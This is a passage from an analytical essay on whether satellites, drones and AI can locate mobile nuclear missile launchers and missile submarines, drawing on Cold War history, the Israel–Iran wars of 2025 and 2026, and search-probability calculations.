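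MacDonald's total is about what the older American designs would suggest. According to Fetter and Sankaran's summary, the 21-satellite system would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years, or roughly $3 billion to $4.5 billion per satellite. At that price, 50 satellites would cost about $160 billion to $230 billion.

Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds satellites that weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5 million to $10 million each and show details as small as 25 centimetres. Launching one costs around $130,000 at the price per kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran give for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, compared with more than $5 million at the Space Shuttle's price.

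But the saving is much smaller than it looks. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these small radars can survey only about one-hundredth as much ground as the radars in the 2007 study, where each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion. It would therefore take about a hundred small satellites to survey as much ground as one large one, and together they would cost $500 million to $1 billion to build. By this measure, the cost of watching a given area has fallen by at most half, before adjusting for inflation.

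Matching the capacity of 50 large satellites would take about 5,000 small ones, which would cost $25 billion to $50 billion. Replacing and operating the satellites and processing an enormous amount of data would add to that cost. A determined great power could afford the total, so MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion dollars probably no longer rules the project out.

Small satellites have another advantage that the price per area doesn't capture. Thousands of them would pass over a given road so often that crews would have few chances to move between passes, which is one of the cheapest countermeasures. Other countermeasures would work better against small satellites because their weaker radars receive weaker echoes. These radars are easier to jam, and a stealth cover can hide a launcher from them at closer range. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable adversary should be able to counter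 persistent tracking, but they doubt that governments will trust camouflage and deception enough to forgo more nuclear weapons.

Satellite constellations are growing quickly. When Fetter and Sankaran wrote in late 2024, ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites and at least four other companies were planning constellations. China had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to use them for military surveillance and targeting. Defense Magazine's *Surviving the First Strike* (2026) reports that military reconnaissance has shifted from a few large satellites to dense constellations of smaller ones, with hundreds or thousands planned.

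Such totals alone are a poor measure of the ability to find mobile missile launchers. Many of the satellites carry cameras or detect radio signals, and a radar satellite can take excellent still pictures without being able to follow moving vehicles. MacDonald's threshold of 50 is also not directly comparable to a count of small satellites, because 50 of ICEYE's would have about half the surveying capacity of a single large satellite.

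Russian strategists are nonetheless highly alarmed by commercial radar satellites, which undermine the country's traditional reliance on camouflage and deception, according to FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026). They regard Western commercial constellations as legitimate military targets. Large constellations are hard to destroy, because losing a few satellites makes little difference and the owner can launch more. But a state that fears for its launchers would have reason to jam or attack satellites early in a crisis, and the other side could easily interpret this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

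### Telling launchers from other vehicles

The road-coverage figures for North Korea assume that any launcher a sensor captures is also recognized. Loss objects that this assumption leaves out the work of turning sensor data into a list of targets. AI is well suited to that work. In 2018, the US military was already funding research on software that searches satellite pictures for signs of missile launch preparations.

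Launchers are hard to identify from space because they are extremely rare among vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software which mistakes only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. The table shows why, using an imaginary large country with 100 launchers on the road and 100 million other vehicles, and assuming the software recognizes 90 per cent of the launchers.

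| Other vehicles mistaken for launchers | False targets | Real launchers marked | Chance that a marked vehicle is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 90 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 90 | 99% |

If the attacker uses eight warheads per target, an error rate of one in 10,000 means it would need about 80,000 warheads, more than 20 times the American stockpile. With an error rate of one in a million, it would need about 1,500, which the United States has.

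An attacker can get closer to that figure without better image recognition. It can ignore cars and search only for large trucks in regions where missile units operate. If this leaves 1 million vehicles instead of 100 million, an error rate of one in 10,000 produces only 100 false targets. It can also look twice and count only the vehicles marked both times. If the errors were independent, this would cut the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, though the share of real launchers found would fall from 90 to 81 per cent. In practice, a crane that resembles a launcher in one radar picture will probably resemble one in the next. A second look helps more when it comes from a different kind of sensor, which is the best argument for combining sensor types.

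Few tests on missile targets have been published. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program, reported in 2021, that had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. When the testers switched to several missiles seen from nearly overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. If an attacker believed it had found 90 per cent of launchers when it had found only 25 per cent, and its warheads worked nine times in ten, it would expect 19 out of 100 launchers to survive, but about 77 would.

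That program is old for an AI system, and current systems handle unfamiliar angles much better. Its overconfidence is the more lasting concern, because an attacker would have to rely on the software's own estimate of its accuracy in untested conditions.

Loss points out that training data is another constraint, because analysts have few confirmed pictures of launchers and many of other vehicles. A program rewarded only for accuracy can then do well by never reporting a launcher. In the imaginary country, it would be right 99.9999 per cent of the time. Developers can penalize missed launchers more heavily or add artificial pictures, but Loss warns that artificial pictures may train the software to report launchers where there are none. In 2019 he also made the broader prediction that machine learning would remain confined to narrow problems, but today's general-purpose models are not.

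Better AI does not guarantee that mobile launchers can be found, because the defender can alter what appears in the images. In the 1991 Gulf War, many of the launchers that American-led aircrews believed they had destroyed were decoys. Fetter and Sankaran think disguising real launchers as ordinary trucks may work even better. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried in a vehicle that looked identical to a common truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of such trucks on Soviet roads.

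China's DF-31 launcher is 18 metres long and weighs about 56 tonnes by Li's estimate, which is close to the limit for ordinary Chinese roads. Li suspects that China accepted a smaller missile, with less range and explosive power, so that the launcher could use these roads. A launcher that needs no special roads can mix with far more traffic, so the attacker has to rule out more vehicles.

The defender can also attack the recognition software. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image, sometimes invisible to a person, can make a program misclassify it. Some of these tricks work on physical objects, such as stop signs altered to confuse self-driving cars. Changes that fool one program often fool others, so a defender might develop a camouflage pattern against its own software and have some hope of fooling a rival's. In a 2020 paper that Fetter and Sankaran cite, researchers defeated 13 proposed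 ways to protect software from such tricks. The same research suggests that no single trick defeats every protection. A pattern painted on a truck also has to work from many angles, in radar as well as in photographs.

Both sides would therefore enter a crisis without knowing whose methods work. The defender cannot test its camouflage on the enemy's secret software, and the attacker may not have seen all of that camouflage, since a careful defender keeps some of it out of peacetime exercises. As with silos, leaders who already expect to be attacked might still consider imperfect results "good enough", in Loss's words.

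Fear of being tracked could also change how China handles its warheads, even if the tracking doesn't work. Li expected China to keep warheads off its mobile missiles in peacetime as long as its leaders believed they could hide the launchers. If they stopped believing this because of American claims about tracking, he warned, they might put the warheads on the missiles and drive them around the country, which would increase the risk of accidents and theft.

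## Launcher hunts in real wars, 1991 to 2026

No state has tried to destroy another's whole force of nuclear missiles, so the closest test of these calculations is the record of air forces hunting launchers of conventionally armed missiles. Results range from no confirmed launcher kills in Iraq in 1991 to the more than 300 that Israel claimed in Iran in 2026.

### The search for Iraqi Scuds

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers, but analysts could not confirm afterwards that it had destroyed any. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) quotes this finding from James Acton. It also quotes the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's post-war study, which called the launchers "remarkably elusive and survivable". Some attacks may have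 succeeded without leaving proof, but the finding suggests that aircrews' reports, many of which described decoys, were unreliable.

Long and Green think the Scud hunt is a misleading guide to hunting nuclear missiles. American intelligence had hardly studied the Scud force before the war and had not identified its launch sites or hiding places. Iraqi crews received orders by telephone line or courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. The attackers used aircraft with conventional bombs, which must land much closer to a target than a nuclear warhead to destroy it. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as the SS-25, the Soviet Union's road-mobile intercontinental missile, and is harder to spot. The stakes were low because Scuds were inaccurate and carried conventional explosives, so American commanders took few risks to find them.

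A nuclear state could also use telephone lines and couriers instead of radio, but it would have less control over its launchers. Long and Green argue that orders would reach the launchers slowly, and that an attack on the leadership or the telephone network could stop them altogether. A government could avoid this by authorizing crews in advance to fire, which would also loosen its control, but most have been reluctant to do so.

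### Listening to Soviet launchers

Long and Green's main evidence comes from the Cold War. In July 1985, the year the SS-25 entered service, the US government ordered an urgent programme to make mobile missiles targetable. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force.

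An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a support vehicle, a fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle, and their radio traffic could reveal where they were. Analysts could probably trace a signal only to within several kilometres. But if a crew reported reaching a numbered site, and analysts had learned over many months which place the number meant, they knew the group's exact position. The US Air Force also worked on aiming missiles faster, and a 1988 analysis found that the Air Force could assign new targets to ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes.

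The effectiveness of these efforts is still secret. The National Security Agency's history has two pages on mobile missiles, but censors removed all of the text. The intelligence historian Matthew Aid says the agency intercepted communications from the rail-mobile SS-24 and the shorter-range SS-20. A stealthy drone meant to follow launchers inside the Soviet Union never entered service because the Cold War ended and funding stopped.

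This is good evidence that the United States tried hard to listen and had some success, but it does not show how many launchers the United States could have located at any one moment. Meeting even the more ambitious goal of 75 per cent would leave about 50 of Russia's present 198 mobile launchers.

Long and Green also predicted that stealthy drones would be able to follow mobile missiles in countries with weak air defences, and they named Iran as one such country.

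### Iran, June 2025

Israel's 12-day war against Iran met several of the conditions missing in 1991. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence, it regarded the missiles as a grave threat, and its drones could stay overhead for hours. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports Israel's claim that it destroyed 120 launchers, or a third of Iran's force.

Israel made that claim only a few days into the war, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), and later totals are higher. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* gives an Israeli media count of about 150 to 200. According to the news site Hvylya's summary of their article, the analysts Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda put the losses at about half of some 400 launchers. These figures could all be right, since the hunt continued until the ceasefire. But the public evidence is mostly Israeli statements and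 videos from armed drones, and the missile analyst Decker Eveleth calls the exact number unclear in *The 12 Day War, Part II* (Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, 2025).

The fall in Iran's rate of fire is easier to verify. Iran launched about 200 missiles on the first night, about 40 per cent of those it fired at Israel during the war. It had reportedly planned an opening salvo of 1,000. By the fourth day it was firing 30 or fewer at a time, sometimes fewer than ten.

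Destroyed launchers explain only part of this. Israel killed the commanders of Iran's missile force in their bunker during the first hours, and Iran fired its first salvo 16 hours after the attack began. Iran kept most of its launchers in deep tunnels known as missile cities. Israel could not destroy the tunnels, but it bombed the entrances at several western bases and trapped the launchers inside.

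Agents inside Iran helped start the campaign. Israel had smuggled in attack drones, and Eveleth reports that special forces teams struck air defences in western Iran. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* points out that such drones can hide in a commercial truck, so distance gives much less warning than it used to.

Israeli aircraft and drones then did most of the hunting. Israel won control of the air in under four days, according to CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) describes armed drones that stayed constantly over key areas and hit some launchers shortly before they could fire.

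### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and fought until a ceasefire in April. An Israeli military official claimed that strikes had destroyed 200 launchers, half of Iran's force, in the first 24 hours, according to Jewish News' *Half of Iran’s missile launchers destroyed in first 24 hours*. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) reported that Israel claimed more than 300 by 9 March. After 24 days, Israel claimed about 335, or 70 per cent of Iran's launch capacity, according to JNS's *Inside the Israeli Air Force’s hunt for Iran’s launchers*.

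If these claims are comparable, the rate at which Israel disabled launchers fell sharply, from 200 on the first day to about 11 a day over the next nine days and two or three a day over the following two weeks. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported the same slowdown in mid-March, when a week of heavy bombing had hardly changed the Israeli estimate.

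The launchers that remained were underground or well hidden. Crews loaded the missile and entered its flight data inside a tunnel, which took an hour or more, and then drove out to fire. They could set up and launch from a prepared site in as little as ten minutes, but launching from a roadside or field could take 30 minutes longer. Crews hid some launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges, but trucks had to bring new missiles, and this traffic could reveal the hiding places. The attackers collapsed some tunnel entrances and seem to have left others open to watch them.

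Strikes could miss even a launcher in plain view. JNS interviewed an Israeli drone operator whose crew and a second drone attacked two launchers that were preparing to fire on the first morning. They hit both, but three of their five shots missed. The missiles stayed on the ground long enough for the drones to try again, though the operator had seen two other missiles take off while the drone was on its way there.

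Israeli and American estimates of how much of Iran's missile capability survived differ widely. The American figures come from intelligence assessments that officials described to reporters (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*; Mazzetti, Entous and Barnes, *For Iran, Flexing Control Over Waterway Is New Deterrent*, 2026; Oman Observer, *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*; The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, 2026).

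| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Share of launchers Iran had left | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Israel | about a third | The Express Tribune |
| Late March | Israel | about 30% | JNS |
| 2 April | Israel | 20–25% | Britzky and colleagues |
| 2 April | United States | about half | Britzky and colleagues |
| 18 April | United States | more than 60% | Mazzetti and colleagues |
| Early May | United States | about 75% | Oman Observer |
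| 12 May | United States | about 70% | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

Much of the disagreement is about launchers trapped underground. Israel counted them as lost, while the American figure of 2 April may have counted them as surviving. After the ceasefire, Iran dug out about 100. The buried launchers may not explain the whole gap, because Mazzetti and colleagues report that Iran could reach half its launchers when the fighting stopped, before it recovered the buried ones.

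The later American figures are fairly consistent. The Israeli claims imply that Iran began the war with 400 to 480 launchers. Half of that is 200 to 240, and another 100 from the tunnels would make 300 to 340, or 71 to 75 per cent of the original force. On this reading, more than five weeks of bombing permanently destroyed only 100 to 140 launchers. The number destroyed could be higher if Iran also repaired or replaced some.

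The US government rejects these assessments. A Pentagon spokesman called the report of 2 April "completely wrong", and officials pointed to a 90 per cent fall in missile attacks. That figure measures how well the campaign kept launchers from firing, not how many it destroyed. FDD's Long War Journal (2026), which put the surviving share at 20 to 50 per cent, criticised official statistics for not separating destroyed, damaged and buried sites. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

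### Russian bombers in the open

The Russian bombers that Ukraine attacked in June 2025 were parked in the open at known airfields, so Ukraine did not have to search for them. Its security service spent 18 months preparing the operation, in which small armed drones took off from cargo trucks. CSIS reports that the operation successfully targeted 40 aircraft, including long-range bombers, and cites expert estimates that it damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers.

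The attack probably harmed Russia's ability to retaliate less than the percentage suggests because, according to Podvig, Russian planners never counted on bombers surviving. The attack is more worrying for mobile missiles still in their garrisons, which are also at known locations. A truck full of drones could attack a garrison without the warning that a missile launch gives.

### What AI contributed

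CSIS and *Shallow Ramparts* credit the results of June 2025 to intelligence, smuggled weapons, blocked tunnels and control of the air, and neither mentions AI in its explanation.

Officials have said more about 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war* (All Israel News) describes a system that helped Israel set priorities and plan waves of strikes. These accounts mainly cover choosing targets and planning strikes rather than finding hidden launchers.

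ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* reports that the Israeli military uses AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks independently, to detect launchers. ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* explains why this could help. A drone that flies for ten hours might film a concealed launcher for one minute, and a tired person watching the screen might miss it. Software that reliably spotted launchers in such brief footage would find more of them with the same number of drones.

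Neither government has published how many launchers its software found that analysts would have missed. The Jerusalem Post reported that an Israeli officer whose unit supplies the data systems kept the details of missile targeting classified. The slowdown after the first ten days suggests one limit of the software. It can search images faster, but it cannot find launchers inside mountains because the images do not show them.

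Paul Bracken anticipated much of this in a 2020 report for FPRI. He argued that no single sensor would make mobile missiles easy to find, and that the breakthrough would come from AI that combined drone video, hacked computers, phone tracking, satellites and human informants. Israel's campaigns support his view that combining sources is valuable. They are weaker evidence for the role he gave AI, because Israel could also fly over the target almost freely, an advantage his argument did not depend on.

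### From Iran to a nuclear force

That freedom would be hard to repeat. Israel had already destroyed some of Iran's best air defence radars in 2024, and the rest of the system was poorly connected. Even so, the United States had reportedly lost 11 Reaper drones by 9 March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*. China could shoot down far more. CSIS thinks the United States could not be sure of air superiority in a war with China, and *Shallow Ramparts* judges that Israel's method looks infeasible there. North Korea is different because its air defences are probably as bad as Iran's or worse.

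An Iranian crew needed ten minutes outside its tunnel. Without drones overhead, it would often have finished before a missile could hit it, since even a submarine-launched missile takes 14 minutes to arrive in Li's calculation.

The best result on record is the one Israel claimed for the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. An attacker that did as well against Russia's mobile launchers would leave half of them intact and give Russia most of a day to fire.

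The campaigns also depended on enemy launches to show which sites still worked. In 2026, Israeli planners assumed that a site which had not launched for several days was probably blocked, and sent aircraft to the sites that were still firing. A nuclear force would give no such clues until it retaliated, when the hunt would already have failed. Israel could also accept missing some launchers because each missile carried conventional explosives. In June 2025, about 50 to 60 of the roughly 500 missiles that Iran fired got through or landed where Israel chose not to intercept them. Most observers considered that campaign a success, but the same result with nuclear warheads would have been a failure.

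The record understates how easily a nuclear attacker could destroy launchers. American planners sealed many tunnels instead of destroying them because they had few bombs that could reach so deep and wanted to save some for a possible war in Asia. Nuclear weapons are much more powerful, so an attacker using them could destroy a launcher without knowing exactly which barn it was in. The Iranian campaigns are therefore a better guide to how hard launchers are to find than to how hard they are to destroy.

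Other states are likely to copy what worked for Iran and avoid what failed. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) expects North Korea to build more launchers and decoys, and perhaps to spread its missiles among many small bunkers instead of a few large ones. North Korea may also send launchers into the field earlier in a crisis, or whenever American forces build up nearby. *Shallow Ramparts* adds that North Korea could conclude it must fire first.

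Such moves would protect the launchers but alarm everyone else. Bracken calls a full dispersal of mobile missiles "an extraordinary, dangerous threshold", which no country had crossed when he wrote. He feared that a rival able to locate the dispersed launchers might attack them with conventional weapons, without first having to decide on nuclear war.

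## Finding missile submarines

A missile submarine can stay under water for its whole patrol and fire from there, whereas a mobile launcher has to leave its tunnel to fire, and a satellite or drone may see it. Radar and most radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, light fades within a few hundred metres at best, and a submarine's magnetic field weakens quickly with distance. Sound is the only signal that travels far under water, so navies have mostly hunted submarines by listening for them.

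### How far sound carries

Passive sonar detects the noise of a submarine's machinery, its propeller and the water flowing past its hull. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find a silent submarine, but the pulse also reveals the searcher. Both have to pick out a faint signal from the noise of waves, ships and animals.

If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. A sonar that can detect a submarine 50 km away would therefore have to come within 5 km to detect one that gives off a hundredth as much sound. Quieting protects a submarine by shrinking the area each searcher can cover.

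Temperature, pressure and salinity also affect how the sea bends and weakens sound, so the same sonar can detect submarines much farther away in some places than in others. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming oceans will change how sound travels and how well submarines can hide. Detection ranges that navies measured decades ago may no longer be accurate.

### Searching, waiting and following

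Suppose a submarine is somewhere in an area $A$, and a searcher moves through it at speed $v$ for a time $t$. The searcher detects anything within a strip of width $w$, called the sweep width, so it covers an area of $wvt$. If it moves at random and sometimes covers the same water twice, its chance of detecting the submarine is

$$P = 1 - e^{-wvt/A}.$$

One searcher with a sweep width of 10 km and a speed of 20 km/h has about a 0.5 per cent chance of detecting a submarine in a day in an area of a million square kilometres. A hundred searchers have about a 38 per cent chance, and it takes about 480 to reach 90 per cent. The table shows the chance that a hundred searchers detect one submarine in a day.

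| Sweep width | 1 million sq km | 10 million sq km | 300 million sq km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 10 km | 38% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 100 km | 99% | 38% | 2% |

The last column is roughly the area in which an American missile submarine can patrol and still reach targets in Russia, according to Fetter and Sankaran. A submarine with shorter-range missiles has less room to hide.

The formula is only a rough guide, because searchers that divide up the area do better than random ones, and a submarine that hears them coming can move away. The area to search also grows quickly once a searcher loses contact. After one day, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within about 180,000 square kilometres.

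An attacker can wait for submarines at a narrow passage instead of searching the open ocean. A line of 25 sensors, each able to detect a submarine 5 km away, could cover a strait 250 km wide, about the width of the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines. Continuously watching 300 million square kilometres of ocean would take almost 4 million of the same sensors. But the line detects a submarine only when it crosses, so it is useless against submarines that never need to use the passage.

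The third method is trailing, in which an attack submarine detects a missile submarine near its port or at a barrier and follows it. Trailing keeps the target's position up to date, which an attacker needs for a first strike, but it requires at least one attack submarine for every target.

### The American hunt for Soviet submarines

The United States combined barriers with trailing during the Cold War. Its main listening system was SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones. SOSUS used a layer of the deep ocean where sound moves more slowly than in the water above or below. Sound leaving this layer bends back into it, so it travels very far with little loss. Long and Green explain in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that SOSUS could detect submarines hundreds of miles away but could not locate them precisely enough for an attack.

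Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so to threaten the United States, the submarines had to leave their northern bases and pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The United States used SOSUS to direct attack submarines to them, and some followed a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol. Trailing was so common that American submarines collided with the ones they were following at least three times in 1970.

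When an attack submarine lost contact with its target, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the target again quickly, which made a large difference to the share of time it was tracked. For example, a hunter with a 2 per cent chance of losing its target each day has only about a 30 per cent chance of keeping unbroken contact for 60 days. But if finding the target again takes a day on average, the hunter is in contact about 98 per cent of the time. If it takes ten days, that falls to 83 per cent.

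The physicist Richard Garwin thought it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. Long and Green treat this as an example of misplaced confidence in submarines. Their evidence shows that the United States trailed many Soviet submarines, but not that it ever trailed all of them at once.

*The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" of American submarine hunting and the 1980s a period of "Acoustic Parity". Soviet submarines were becoming quieter, and their missiles were improving. The Delta class, which entered service in the 1970s, could hit the United States from waters near the Soviet Union, so it no longer had to cross the Atlantic barrier, and Soviet ships and aircraft could protect it. These protected areas, known as bastions, were too shallow for the deep layer that carried sound to SOSUS, so even the fairly noisy Deltas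 were hard to hear from far away.

The US Navy responded by moving its sensors closer. Ships towed long lines of microphones near the bastions, and the navy developed temporary listening networks that it could lay at short notice. Attack submarines could still wait outside Soviet ports. The United States also reportedly learned the tactics and timing of Soviet patrols by tapping undersea military cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk.

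Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. Soviet leaders, who had a spy ring inside the US Navy, also seem to have taken the threat seriously. Neither fact shows how many submarines would have survived an attack, and much of the record remains secret. But the Cold War does show that the size of the ocean alone doesn't make submarines safe, because a noisy submarine that has to pass a known barrier can be easier to follow than a truck.

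### China's noisy submarines

China has some of the disadvantages that the Soviet Union had. In *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, Wu (2011) calculated how well the Type 094, China's main missile submarine, could survive, and found it noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water, where sound usually fades faster and background noise is often loud. He thought China urgently needed to build quieter submarines.

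A comparison by US naval intelligence supported him. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency ranked China's newest nuclear submarines as noisier than Soviet ones from the 1970s. It also expected the Type 095, a future Chinese attack submarine, to be noisier than a Russian class built 20 years earlier. These rankings come from a rival navy and don't include measured sound levels, but a rival navy is also most likely to have recordings of the submarines.

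Wu's second difficulty is that missiles fired from Chinese coastal waters would face up to three layers of American missile defence, beginning with interceptors on ships near China. Firing from farther out could avoid some of these defences, but the submarines would first have to cross straits where the United States and its allies can listen for them.

The search formula shows why keeping submarines in protected home waters is still attractive. In a protected area of 100,000 square kilometres, ten searchers with a sweep width of 10 km would have a 38 per cent chance of detecting a submarine in a day. If the submarine were quiet enough to cut the sweep width to 1 km, the chance would fall to 5 per cent. China's ships, aircraft and shore-based missiles could also keep most of the searchers out.

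Five years after Wu, the Carnegie Endowment (2016) still saw high noise and poor geography as the Type 094's main weaknesses. China has since improved the design and is developing a successor, the Type 096, which should be quieter. Wu's conclusion may therefore be out of date for the newest submarines, though outsiders have no published measurements to test this.

### An 80 per cent chance of transparent oceans

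The best-known forecast that submarines will no longer be able to hide comes from the Australian National University. *Transparent Oceans* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) puts the chance that the oceans become transparent by the 2050s at 80 per cent, where "transparent" means that sensors would cover the ocean finely enough to detect large unusual objects such as submarines.

The number came from structured expert judgement. At a two-day workshop in May 2019, scientists and defence specialists discussed developments that could affect submarine detection. The study reduced these to ten, including new sensors, batteries, underwater communication, drones and better ways of hiding. The group started each at even odds and judged how strongly it would influence the others. They gave most fast-moving fields, such as computing, a 90 per cent chance of driving progress elsewhere, and steadier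 fields, such as batteries, a 75 per cent chance.

They then read 16 publications, rated the reliability of each, and recorded what each implied about the ten developments. A program called Intelfuze combined these judgements using subjective logic, a form of probability calculation that also tracks how uncertain each probability is.

| Assumptions | Chance of transparent oceans | Certainty of the estimate |
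|---|---|---|
| All factors included | 80% | 79% |
| Searcher has no geographical advantage | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in hiding submarines | 88% | 77% |
| Neither geographical advantage nor progress in hiding | 83% | 65% |

Progress in hiding lowers the chance only from 88 to 80 per cent, and Bradbury and colleagues concluded that the task of staying hidden "may be insuperable". But the effect is small largely because they assigned progress in hiding a 75 per cent influence on the outcome and each of the two factors that favour detection 90 per cent.

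The evidence was also thin. Of the 26 opinions they recorded about progress in detection, they set 23 at 90 per cent. For one of these, they counted a study that detected sharks from DNA in seawater as support for the claim that new sensors will find quiet submarines. A single think-tank report from 2015 supplied opinions on eight of the ten developments and was the only source on batteries.

Turning many promising technologies into a working system is also difficult. A network of underwater drones needs good sensors, batteries, vehicles, communications and integration all at once. If each of the five has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 59 per cent. At 75 per cent each, it is 24 per cent. The successes would probably be correlated, which would raise these figures.

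Bradbury and colleagues were open about their method and preferred words such as "likely" to exact numbers, to avoid "spurious quantification". Their result is best read as a record of what one informed group believed in 2019. The foreword to their study cites the naval historian Norman Friedman, who reached the opposite conclusion in the same series. He expected missile submarines to become less vulnerable, because better knowledge of the ocean would help crews choose places where their submarines are hard to find.

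### The case for opaque oceans

Sceptics mostly accept that sensors will improve, but argue that the improvements do not overcome the size of the ocean or the weakness of the signals. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most discussed in the debate and judged a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and only gradually.

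Sanchez gives his reasons in the abstract of an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. He argues that quantum sensors and new acoustic sensors do not address what limits detection today, and that satellites and lidar, which measures reflected laser pulses, would need advances far beyond what now seems plausible. China has a research programme that aims to locate submarines at depths of up to 500 metres using lidar on satellites, but that goal is weak evidence that the method will work.

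Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans*, argues that how easily missile submarines can be found depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. This view fits the Cold War record better than a single forecast for all oceans does. American submarines leave port almost directly into deep water, and their missiles have long ranges. Stefanick (2025) expects hunting them to require enormous military spending, with a highly uncertain result. An American rival's submarines might be much easier to find.

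Earlier predictions of transparent oceans also failed. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s, a recurring fear that some invention would expose submarines. It calls this fear partly unfalsifiable, since nobody can prove that no such invention is coming. But past false alarms are weak evidence about technologies that did not exist then, and the United States did follow Soviet submarines in some of those years.

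### Magnetic fields and other silent signals

Even a perfectly silent submarine disturbs its surroundings. Its steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, its mass slightly alters gravity, and its movement leaves a wake. According to an article from City St George's, University of London, sensitive magnetic sensors and satellite radar that detects faint surface ripples will probably leave submarines with fewer places to hide.

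A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect it at ten times the distance. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a missile submarine that has little remaining magnetism from a few hundred metres. A superconducting quantum sensor that is 1,000 times more sensitive could do so from a few kilometres. A sensor at the theoretical limit might reach 10 km.

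Those ranges assume the sensor can distinguish the submarine's magnetic signal from all others. The Earth's magnetic field naturally varies by far more than the tiny signals such a sensor can measure. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT thesis, makes the same point and concludes that quantum magnetic sensors are unlikely to undermine nuclear deterrence.

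Fetter and Sankaran then consider a reliable sensor with a range of 5 km. Scanning the whole 300 million square kilometres once a day would take about 10,000 aircraft flying continuously at 120 km/h, or 100,000 underwater drones at 12 km/h. Unless the searchers avoided covering the same water twice, they would still miss a given submarine 37 per cent of the time, according to the random-search formula. Doubling the sensor's range to the theoretical limit would still require about 5,000 aircraft in the air at all times.

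Quantum sensors that measure gravity can detect a submarine from a few hundred metres away at best. Magnetic sensors look more useful in narrow passages, or for tracking a very quiet submarine already found by other means.

### What AI can add

AI is most useful when a submarine's signal reaches the sensor but people or older software cannot recognize it. A sonar recording may contain the regular hum of a submarine's pump beneath the noise of several cargo ships. Software trained on many recordings might detect that hum when it is too faint for an operator to recognize.

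The gain in range depends on how much weaker a signal the software can recognize. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a sonar that needs half as strong a signal can detect a submarine about 40 per cent farther away. In the example with a hundred searchers and a million square kilometres, that would raise the daily chance of detection from 38 to about 49 per cent. Recognizing a signal a tenth as strong would raise it to 78 per cent. A submarine built to give off a tenth as much sound would cancel that gain.

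Sanchez judges from published tests of such software that the progress is gradual. Navies keep recordings of real missile submarines secret, so outside researchers cannot easily use them to train or test software. The published results could therefore understate what navies can do, but they could also overstate it if the test recordings are easier for the software than conditions at sea.

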